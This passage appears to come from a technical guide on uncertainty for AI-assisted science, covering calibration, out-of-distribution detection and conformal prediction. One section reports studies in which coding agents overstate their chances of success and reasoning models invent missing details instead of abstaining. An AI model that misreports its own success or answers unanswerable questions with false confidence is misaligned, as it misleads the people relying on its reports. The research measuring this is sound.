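A system can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. The system got 130 of its 200 answers right. If it had stated 65 per cent confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to check.

A separate measure of how well confidence ranks the answers is therefore useful. A common one is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Here the AUROC is about 0.55, so the system's confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

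The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, scored as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The system scores 0.245, slightly worse than the 0.2275 it would get by always assigning a probability of 65 per cent.

Recalibration can correct the probabilities. Platt scaling, for instance, fits a curve that converts a system's stated confidence into the accuracy observed on calibration data. In the example, this would change 90 per cent to 70 and leave 60 unchanged. The calibration error would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.225, but the AUROC would stay at 0.55 because the answers' ranking by confidence would be the same.

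The correction becomes less reliable as later cases differ more from the calibration data. If the system then answers questions about enzymes at 70 °C and only 40 of its 100 most confident answers are right, the corrected figure of 70 per cent is 30 points too high. The chemist could not have found this error using the old data, and so has to repeat the check on cases that resemble the new ones, such as a held-out temperature range or family of enzymes.

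### How calibration changes under shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used. Temperature scaling, a recalibration method that rescales all of a network's scores by one number, worked well on undistorted images but lost much of its benefit as the distortion increased. In a separate test on advertising data, it gave worse Brier scores under shift than no recalibration at all.

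Ensembles performed best in most of these tests. Their advantage didn't come just from having more parameters, since single networks with twice as many filters showed no improvement under medium or strong shifts.

The AstraZeneca study is more realistic for drug research because the shift came from the company's own changing projects. Friesacher and colleagues divided the history of each laboratory test into five periods. They trained models on the earliest one to three periods, used the next for calibration and tested on the one after that. Each model estimated the probability that a compound had a desired property.

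The data shifted more in the seven tests that measured activity against a particular drug target, because chemists tried different families of compounds over time and the share of active ones changed. It shifted less in the other eight, which measured general properties such as solubility and toxicity.

On the general tests, ensembles and Bayesian networks mostly gave better-calibrated probabilities than a plain network. On the target-specific tests, ensembles were the best alternative to the plain network but rarely beat it. On a score that penalises confident errors, each was among the best methods in 13 of 21 comparisons. The extra computation an ensemble requires therefore helped least where the shift was largest.

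Friesacher and colleagues suggest that the changing share of active compounds was responsible. Disagreement between networks can reveal an unfamiliar molecule, but not that active compounds have become more common. The researchers also cite an earlier study of the same data in which models predicted the measured values instead of a yes-or-no label. There, uncertainty methods did improve on the plain network for the target-specific tests. A chemist with the original measurements should therefore be wary of reducing them to "active" and "inactive" before training.

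Recalibration helped the ensembles on 8 of the 15 tests, and its benefit shrank as the calibration compounds became less like the test compounds. The best method often changed from one period to the next, so Friesacher and colleagues recommend re-evaluating the models whenever new data arrive.

### Which methods still rank the errors?

A chemist who can check only 20 of 200 predictions needs the worst predictions to have the highest uncertainty, but she doesn't need exact probabilities. The worst predictions sometimes still have the highest uncertainty after calibration has failed.

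Deep ensembles have the best record here. In Ovadia and colleagues' image and text tests, the ensembles were more accurate on the cases where they were more confident, even under shift. For molecules, *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that discarding the most uncertain predictions reduced the average error. The reduction was moderate for familiar molecules and molecules with unusual structures, and much larger when the values being predicted had shifted. On real-world data, the study used ensembles whose members also predicted noise, as in the variance formula above.

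The AstraZeneca ensembles also kept some ability to rank compounds. On the seven target-specific tests, the probability that an ensemble scored a random active compound above a random inactive one ranged from 61 to 96 per cent. Such ranking helps a chemist choose which compounds to make, but it doesn't show whether the ensemble can detect its own errors.

Methods that need less computation did less well on materials. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,375 prediction tasks in which the test materials differed from the training ones. It measured uncertainty by the disagreement between 50 dropout passes and by evidential regression, in which a single network predicts both a value and how much evidence supports it. It also tested a combination of the two.

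They then calculated the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which is 1 if the two put the materials in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. For dropout disagreement, it ranged from 0.02 for stiffness to 0.40 for the energy needed to peel a layer off a material. The combined measure was best on four of the six data sets, but its correlations were only between 0.15 and 0.43. The highest correlation for any method was 0.61, for evidential regression on refractive index.

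A correlation of 0.25 is weak. If uncertainty and error follow a joint normal distribution, then of two materials chosen at random, the one with the higher uncertainty has the larger error about 58 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.61, this rises to about 72 per cent. The benchmark included no ensembles, so its results don't show whether ensembles would have done better on the same tasks.

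Comparing models by their uncertainty can be misleading. When predicting the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, a model called iComFormer had an average error of 130 and an average uncertainty of 0.011. Another, ALIGNN, had an error of 61 and an uncertainty of 4.3. Choosing the model with the lower uncertainty would have more than doubled the error. Tan and colleagues describe iComFormer's uncertainty on this data set as excellent, but low uncertainty is good only when the errors are also small.

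### How well do agents judge their own work?

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate whether an agent built on the same model would fix a software problem. They asked before, during and after each attempt at 100 difficult coding tasks. The estimating agent could read the files but couldn't run the tests that determined success.

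After seeing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73 per cent chance of success, but the true rate was 35 per cent (calibration error 0.42). Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77 per cent when the true rate was 22 per cent (calibration error 0.66), and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 per cent when the true rate was 27 per cent (calibration error 0.37).

The estimates also ranked the attempts poorly. Their AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work began and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it was finished. The AUROC was higher beforehand for all three models, but the difference is too small to be statistically reliable with 100 tasks. Seeing a plausible-looking solution may have made the estimating agent more confident. In one task involving a web browser, it gave a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand because the right setting would be hard to know without an outside reference. It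 gave 82 per cent after seeing the code, which failed.

The agent's doubts during the work were no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, but it fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts. A user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have ended many attempts that would have succeeded.

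Asking the estimating agent to look for bugs before giving a number worked better, reducing calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's AUROC also rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although this could be chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the request lowered confidence about equally for successes and failures, so it didn't help distinguish them. Platt scaling cut that model's calibration error much further, to 0.01, but couldn't improve how well it ranked successes above failures either.

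Much as with the lines at x = 3, agreement between different models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

These were coding tasks with clear tests of success, and newer models have since replaced all three. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) provides more recent figures from actual research. Six models each read seven new papers on language technology and proposed small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. Other agents then ran the experiments.

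The table compares each model's Brier score with the score it would have got by always stating the true share of its experiments that passed. This comparison, calculated here from Kanke's figures, is demanding because nobody could know that share in advance.

| Model | Experiments that passed (%) | Model's Brier score | Score from always stating that share | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
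| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 0.120 | 0.160 | Too high |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30 | 0.169 | 0.210 | Too high |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38 | 0.189 | 0.236 | Too high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 0.199 | 0.250 | Too low |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55 | 0.222 | 0.248 | Too low |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29 | 0.251 | 0.206 | Too high |

Five of the six models beat the comparison, so their forecasts carried information about which experiments would pass. Two of the models underestimated their chances, so overconfidence is no longer universal. GPT-6 Astra's score is low partly because it set itself strict thresholds, which made successes rare and therefore easier to forecast. It still improved on the comparison more than any other model did, by about a quarter.

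Working on the experiments didn't seem to make the agents' forecasts more accurate. When Kanke gave a fresh copy of the same model only the paper and the written proposals, its forecasts were about as accurate. The average forecast of all six models, used as outside judges, scored 0.179, compared with 0.192 for the agents that had designed the experiments. A researcher could therefore get independent forecasts from several models with little effort, though the models may share mistakes.

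Forecasting whether an experiment will pass a threshold is also a different task from judging whether a finished analysis is right, so the newer results don't show that the overconfidence Kaddour and colleagues found in reviews of finished work has gone away.

### Declining to answer

Sometimes the right response is to give no answer. If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, a good assistant asks for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack essential details, and others rest on a false premise or have no known answer.

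The study tested 20 language models and counted how often each one declined to answer, expressed doubt or pointed out the problem with the question. Results ranged from near perfect on one set of unknowable questions to near zero on a set of medical ones. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well, so size hardly mattered. The automatic grader agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time, which is accurate enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

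Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less often on average than the versions without that training, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting them reason for longer usually improved their accuracy on answerable questions but reduced abstention further. They often invented details missing from the question, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to state when it can't.

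A carefully written instruction increased abstention, which suggests that part of the problem is what training rewards. When developers reward only correct final answers, a model might gain by guessing but not by answering "I don't know". The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one.

Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their unanswerable questions by taking ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleting the information needed to solve them. A chemist could do the same with her own data by choosing questions about enzyme stability that her table can answer, removing the relevant rows from a copy, and giving the agent both versions. A careful agent should answer from the full table and decline, or ask for a measurement, when the rows are missing. She needs both versions because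 an agent that always declines would get a perfect score on the incomplete table.

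## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A research system can also decline to answer because the input looks unfamiliar. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can, for example, ask for a measurement or pass the case to a person. Diers and Pigorsch (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* that a score alone isn't enough in practice, because the system has to either accept or reject the input.

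Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. They also set the detector's threshold so that it accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs as familiar, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts.

### How detectors score an input

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes first computes a list of features, the numbers in its last hidden layer. From these it computes a raw score z꜀, called a logit, for each class c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

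p꜀ = exp(z꜀) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The simplest detector takes the highest of these, the maximum softmax probability, and flags inputs for which it is low. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2020, uses the logits directly and flags inputs with high energy:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Suppose a model sorts crystals into metals, semiconductors and insulators. It gives one crystal logits of 4, 1 and 0, and a second crystal logits of 1, −2 and −3. The maximum softmax probability is 0.94 for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy is −4.1 for the first crystal and −1.1 for the second, so the second is more unusual according to the energy score.

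The Mahalanobis distance works with the features instead:

D²(x) = min꜀ (f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀)

Here f(x) is the input's list of features, μ꜀ is the average list for training cases in class c, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an uncorrelated one has a standard deviation of 0.1, an input that is 2 away from the average on the first feature has D² = 4, while an input that is 0.5 away on the second has D² = 25.

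Many prediction models in science return a number instead of a class, so they have no class probabilities. Their developers can still use the Mahalanobis distance by treating all the training data as one class.

A density model estimates p(x), how probable each input is under the training distribution, and flags the improbable ones. Density models range from smoothed histograms to large generative networks.

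### The domain of applicability in chemistry

Chemists had to deal with unfamiliar inputs long before deep learning. A structure–activity model predicts a property of a molecule, such as toxicity, from numbers called descriptors, such as the molecule's weight or how readily it dissolves in fat. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging such models when regulators use them. One is that a model should have a defined domain of applicability, a statement of which molecules it covers.

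The simplest way to define the domain is to record the range of each descriptor in the training data. This can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Chemists can instead measure how similar a new molecule is to its nearest neighbours in the training set. A common measure is the Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number present in at least one of them. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

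For models fitted by linear regression, chemists often use the leverage, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data relative to their spread. For a straight line fitted to n points, it is

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Under a common rule, an input is outside the domain if its leverage exceeds 3p/n, where p is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of training points. Suppose a researcher fits the line from earlier to 20 evenly spaced measurements of y = x² between 0 and 1 (at 0.025, 0.075 and so on). The limit is then 3 × 2/20 = 0.3, so the domain runs from about −0.14 to 1.14. At x = 3 the leverage is 3.8, so the rule rejects the line's prediction of 2.83, where the true value is 9.

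However, the leverage formula doesn't use outcomes, so the domain would be the same if the true law were a straight line and the model were right everywhere. Here, the fitted line is already off by about 0.33 at the edge of the domain, which may or may not be acceptable. A careful statement of the domain therefore also specifies the mechanism. For example, a toxicity model fitted to compounds that disrupt cell membranes doesn't cover compounds that react with proteins, even if their descriptors are similar.

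### Do the scores measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that the popular detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A high softmax probability means that one known label fits much better than the others, and a small Mahalanobis distance means that the network's features for the input resemble those of the training data. An unfamiliar input can pass both tests, because training a network to tell known classes apart doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

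In one experiment, an image classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95 per cent accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network could have learned to tell cats from dogs, but nothing in its training rewarded this.

Detectors can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, show several objects, so a good classifier should have low confidence in any single label. In tests by Li and colleagues, detectors that used the logits separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

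Li and colleagues also tested how much information the features contain about whether an image is unfamiliar. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. On the harder sets of images, even the oracle couldn't clearly separate the two kinds. They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. This is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate images that a linear one can't, but real detectors have an even harder task because they don't have the labels.

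Features that don't help with the task also cause errors. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for detecting one set of unfamiliar images worsened detection of other sets, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

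Density models have a similar problem, though they seem closer to what is needed. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only high values gives 0.921, because most unfamiliar inputs are on that side, but the familiar data contain no information about which side to watch.

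### Ensembles, known outliers and larger models

Ensembles don't solve the problem, because their members' predictions differ over which known label is right, and those differences can vanish with enough familiar data. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a Bayesian last layer trained to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the layer became less uncertain and worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

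Outlier exposure adds examples of unfamiliar inputs to the training data and penalises the network for confident predictions on them. Diers and Pigorsch used photographs of food as their examples and reported that the resulting detectors also flagged other kinds of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found improvements on most of their tests, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers they had used. The method also reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on images of familiar objects whose appearance had changed, such as blurred photographs. This is a serious drawback for a scientist who wants a model to cope with new conditions.

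Adding an "anything else" class also depends on the examples chosen. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice. *AP-OOD* (2026), a newer detector for text models, can learn from familiar data with or without example outliers, which suits developers who have only a few outliers.

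Larger models do improve detection. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, a detector using a small network's maximum softmax probability also accepted 83 per cent of a difficult set of unfamiliar images. The same method accepted 56 per cent with the largest network tested, which had been trained on far more images. But even with that network's features, the oracle's error was more than 5 per cent, and ordinary detectors did worse.

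### Newer tests

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 images that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but had been in its validation set under wrong labels. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. At the same 95 per cent threshold, the best combination of supervised classifier and detector accepted 64.4 per cent of these images, and every method tested accepted at least 51 per cent. The images are unusually hard because people had already mistaken them for known classes, so the result is closer to a worst case than to typical performance. However, a scientist is likely to meet new cases that closely resemble familiar ones, such as a new enzyme family that resembles an old one.

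In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested detectors on materials science. They trained four kinds of network to predict properties such as stiffness, leaving out groups of materials such as carbides or cubic crystals. They tried 15 detectors in 264 combinations of network, property and omitted group. The best detector, which measures how closely an input's features match those of the nearest training case, had an average AUROC of only 0.531.

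A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds did little better, averaging 0.543, although it came close to 1 in some combinations. So the features seem to have contained little usable information about most of the omitted groups. This is surprising, because the networks receive the elements in each crystal as input, and elements define several of the groups. The result needs an independent check before anyone concludes that such detectors rarely work on materials.

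Detectors did much better in some tests in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. In 19 settings, a classifier trained with labels recognised unfamiliar cases with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no ordinary detector matched it. But the gap was sometimes small. On four types of document the network had never seen, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the classifier. Li and colleagues identify a real limit, but a detector can still be useful if the network happens to have learned features that separate the new cases from familiar ones.

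### When can a detector be learned?

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can get close to the best possible detector as it gets more data. It proves that this is impossible in several settings and gives conditions under which it is possible.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a detector is given only an enzyme's melting temperature. Familiar enzymes melt at temperatures spread evenly between 20 and 60 °C, and enzymes from a new family at temperatures spread evenly between 50 and 70 °C. An enzyme that melts at 55 °C could belong to either group. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the detector should accept it when less than a third of all enzymes come from the new family, and flag it otherwise. That share can't be estimated from data on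 familiar enzymes alone, however much there is.

Removing the overlap isn't always enough. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the extended version of the work, considers detectors built from fully connected neural networks, a basic design. These detectors are learnable for every pair of non-overlapping distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A finite sample leaves gaps, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of them.

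They also studied the case where the familiar data come from one of finitely many distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when a single rule can be nearly optimal on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany them. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more hopeful results by adding assumptions. A detector is learnable if either familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie more than some fixed distance apart, or they both don't overlap and have a smooth enough probability density for at least one of the two kinds. In general, the amount of data required can't be stated in advance because it may depend on the problem. It can be stated if the familiar inputs lie within a region of known maximum size.

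These theorems show that a detector's success depends on assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs. A chemist might reasonably assume a clear gap between proteins and plastics, but not between two related enzyme families. Because the theorems concern guarantees across whole classes of problems, they don't imply that a particular detector will fail on a particular data set.

### Why most alarms can be false

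Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if out-of-distribution inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are out-of-distribution, and a detector flags 95 per cent of them but also 5 per cent of the other 9,900. It raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16 per cent of its alarms are correct.

If 20 per cent of the inputs were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 2,300 alarms, and 1,900 of them (83 per cent) would be correct. The detector's AUROC is the same in both cases, so a user also needs to estimate how common unfamiliar inputs are.

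This detector is also better than many real ones. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUROC is about 0.99. At the same false-alarm rate, the best supervised combination in the test by Rozumnyi and colleagues would catch only about 36 of 100 hard unfamiliar inputs, and about 7 per cent of its alarms would be for unfamiliar inputs.

Alarms can be worth checking even if most are false. Suppose a check costs $50 and acting on a seriously wrong prediction costs $2,000. Checking saves money on average if more than one alarm in 40 leads to a correction. With the better detector, about one alarm in six concerns an unfamiliar input. If the model is seriously wrong on half of those, about one alarm in twelve leads to a correction, well above the one in 40 needed.

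### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A model can be right about unfamiliar inputs. If a model trained on inputs between 0 and 1 has learned that y = x² everywhere, it correctly predicts 9 at x = 3, but any sensible detector trained on the same inputs will flag x = 3. In the materials tests by Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, the average error was higher on the omitted group in only 153 of the 264 combinations. In the other 111, a perfect detector of unfamiliar materials would have rejected predictions that were at least as accurate on average as those it accepted.

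The researchers therefore tested whether declining to predict on flagged materials avoids large errors. All the detectors did somewhat better than declining at random, but even the best closed only 37 per cent of the gap between random choice and a perfect ranking of the errors. Where the networks made larger errors on the omitted materials, detectors that used distance or density tended to work better as the difference in error grew. This is encouraging because these detectors were more likely to identify the shifts that did the most damage, but a user can't calculate the difference in error before measuring the new materials.

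A model can also be wrong about familiar inputs if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, which is called concept shift. Suppose a laboratory changes the solution in which it tests enzymes, and every melting temperature falls by 4 °C. If nobody records the solution as an input, the model's predictions stay the same, so each is now 4 °C higher relative to the true value. Scores that depend only on the input also stay the same, so detecting the shift requires new measurements.

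### Choosing a detector and setting its threshold

A chemist who uses a model to predict enzyme stability should first decide whether she wants to discover new enzyme families or avoid bad predictions. To discover new families, she needs a detector that flags unfamiliar enzymes, whether or not the model predicts their stability well. To avoid bad predictions, she should choose an error she can't accept, such as 5 °C, and test whether the detector gives higher scores to predictions that miss by more than that. She can then compare the detector with ensemble disagreement on the same cases, since both rank predictions by risk.

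She can compare the detectors on a regime hold-out that leaves out several enzyme families and a range of temperatures. She should remove these cases from both the model's training data and the data used to fit the detector. In one document test reported by Balachandran, a detector scored an AUROC of 0.326 when the supposedly unfamiliar class was in both datasets, and 0.911 after it was removed from both.

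If no detector works, she can help find the reason by training a classifier on the model's features to tell familiar cases from omitted ones. If the classifier also fails, the features probably lack the necessary information, and she could try measuring similarity between the enzymes' sequences instead. If it succeeds, the features contain the information but the detectors aren't using it. She could then use the classifier itself, provided future cases are likely to resemble the omitted ones.

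The threshold should depend on how many alarms she can check. If she can check 50 familiar enzymes per 1,000, she can set the threshold so that 5 per cent of held-out familiar enzymes exceed it. The standard error of that false-alarm rate is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 held-out enzymes and about 3.4 points with 40. She should then measure how many of the bad predictions in the omitted families and temperatures the threshold catches. If it misses too many, she needs a better detector or the capacity to check more alarms.

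She also needs to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, for example with a new measurement or a slower but more reliable calculation. Because concept shift leaves inputs looking familiar, she should also measure some randomly chosen enzymes that raised no alarm. If the predictions for 60 such enzymes all fall within 5 °C of the measured values, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the unflagged predictions in that batch are off by more than that. If several miss, lowering the alarm threshold may not help, and she should find out whether the relation between enzymes and their stability has changed.

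## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A detector helps a chemist decide which predictions to distrust, but she still needs an error margin for the ones she accepts. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, can supply that margin for any model. It replaces a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, known as the coverage. For a melting temperature, the set is usually an interval, such as 57 to 65 °C. For a classifier, it is a list of labels, such as "metal or semiconductor".

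The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or the data don't follow a normal distribution, but it requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration data. This means that all the cases together would be equally probable in any order. Distribution shift breaks this condition.

### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version has four steps.

1. Fit a model to the training data.
2. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training, and give each one a score for how wrong the model was. The absolute error is a common choice.
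3. Choose α, the share of misses to tolerate, and sort the scores. The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the chemist has 19 calibration enzymes and sets α to 0.1. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, her threshold is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 4 °C and the model predicts 61 °C for a new enzyme, her interval runs from 57 to 65 °C.

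She could also divide each error by the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions for that enzyme. If the 18th smallest ratio is 1.6, an enzyme with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C gets the same margin of 4 °C, and one with a larger standard deviation gets a wider interval.

### Why the coverage holds

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the proof, which only involves counting ranks. The chemist fixed the model before she looked at the new enzyme or the 19 whose scores are known, so if these 20 enzymes are exchangeable, their scores are too. The new enzyme's unknown score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. When it is, at most 17 of the known scores are below it, so it can't exceed the 18th smallest known score, and the interval contains the true temperature.

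For other values of n and α, the probability is at least ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never below 1−α. If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most 1−α + 1/(n+1), so the intervals aren't much wider than they need to be. These bounds don't depend on the quality of the model. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration data, which gives wide intervals with the same coverage.

The calculation also gives the minimum number of calibration cases. With eight cases and α = 0.1, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible outcome. A bounded interval with 90 per cent coverage needs at least nine cases.

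Nine calibration cases are rarely enough in practice, because the 90 per cent coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the chemist might have drawn. With 19 cases and no tied scores, long-run coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

Full conformal prediction does not set data aside. It refits the model for each outcome the set might include, which often gives tighter intervals but takes far more computation.

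### An average over cases

The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. For the straight line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1, the 90 per cent threshold is about 0.12, given plenty of calibration data from that interval. The line's error is below this threshold for x from 0.05 to 0.95 and above it closer to the ends. Coverage is therefore 90 per cent overall, but 100 per cent in the middle and zero near the ends, so a researcher who mostly cares about the ends would get no protection.

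Medicine has a less artificial example of the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Medication Needs* (Diaz-Rincon, Liang et al., 2025) used hospital records from 631 patients to build intervals for future changes in medication. Many patients stay on the same dose between visits. If 80 in 100 did so and the intervals were right for all of them, the intervals could miss half of the 20 patients whose dose has to change and still reach 90 per cent coverage. The method first predicts which patients will need a change and then estimates its size for those patients, so the intervals are built for the cases where doctors have a decision to make.

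Guaranteed 90 per cent coverage for each individual input would be better, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. For continuous inputs such as temperature, a method with such a guarantee has to return a trivial set, according to results reviewed in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025). This is roughly because a finite data set almost never contains the exact input in question. The relationship between input and outcome could be different in a tiny region around that input without the data showing it, so a method that makes no assumptions about the distribution has to allow for every outcome there.

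The chemist can get guaranteed coverage for groups, such as enzyme families, by calibrating separately for each one, though not for a family that nobody has measured. The rank argument then applies within each family. For bounded intervals at 90 per cent coverage, she needs at least nine calibration enzymes per family, or 360 for 40 families.

Prediction sets can also have the right coverage without being useful. A program could ignore the enzyme, return every possible temperature nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise, and achieve exactly 90 per cent coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which each outcome is a whole probability distribution. Applying the four steps directly gives sets with the right coverage, but they have no well-defined size and users have no practical way to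 draw examples from them. An evaluation of a research system should therefore consider how large its sets are as well as how often they contain the truth.

### What a shift does to the guarantee

At x = 3, the line and its conformal margin give an interval from about 2.71 to 2.95, but the true value is 9. The rank argument fails because it assumes a new score is equally likely to have any rank, and a score at x = 3 is certain to be larger than every score from x between 0 and 1.

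Milder shifts reduce coverage less. Tibshirani and colleagues measured the drop using 1,503 NASA readings of the noise made by airfoils (wing cross-sections). They fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data, calibrated it on another quarter and tested it on the rest, over 5,000 random splits. Average coverage was 90.2 per cent, against a target of 90 per cent. They then created a covariate shift by resampling the test cases to favour certain inputs, such as lower sound frequencies. Coverage fell to 82.2 per cent, although the intervals looked the same as before.

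### Weighting by the density ratio

Under covariate shift, the calibration data are still informative, but their inputs occur in different proportions from those in the new data. Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this by weighting each calibration case by the density ratio, which is the probability density of its input in the new data divided by its density in the calibration data.

Suppose enzymes from heat-loving organisms make up a third of the old data and 60 per cent of the new. Their density ratio is 0.6/0.333, or 1.8. For the other enzymes it is 0.4/0.667, or 0.6. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so the chemist can use weights of 3 and 1.

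Say she has nine calibration enzymes with errors of 1, 2, 3, ..., 9 °C. The six with the smallest errors are ordinary enzymes with weight 1 each, and the other three come from heat-loving organisms and have weight 3 each. The new enzyme is also from a heat-loving organism, so it also has weight 3. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The total weight is 6 + 9 + 3 = 18.

At α = 0.2, the threshold is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 14.4, which is 80 per cent of the total. The accumulated weight is 12 at an error of 8 °C and 15 at 9 °C, so the threshold is 9 °C. Without weights, the threshold would have been the eighth smallest error, 8 °C.

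At α = 0.1, she needs a weight of 16.2, but all nine calibration enzymes together have only 15, so the threshold is infinite and the interval is unbounded. The unweighted method would have reported a margin of 9 °C. The unbounded interval is correct, because these data can't support a 90 per cent claim about this enzyme. The most they can support with a bounded interval is 15/18, or 83 per cent.

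The same thing happens, more severely, where the old data contain nothing like the new input. At x = 3 the old density is zero, so no finite density ratio exists. Reweighting can't correct for this because it only changes how much the existing cases count.

### Estimating the weights

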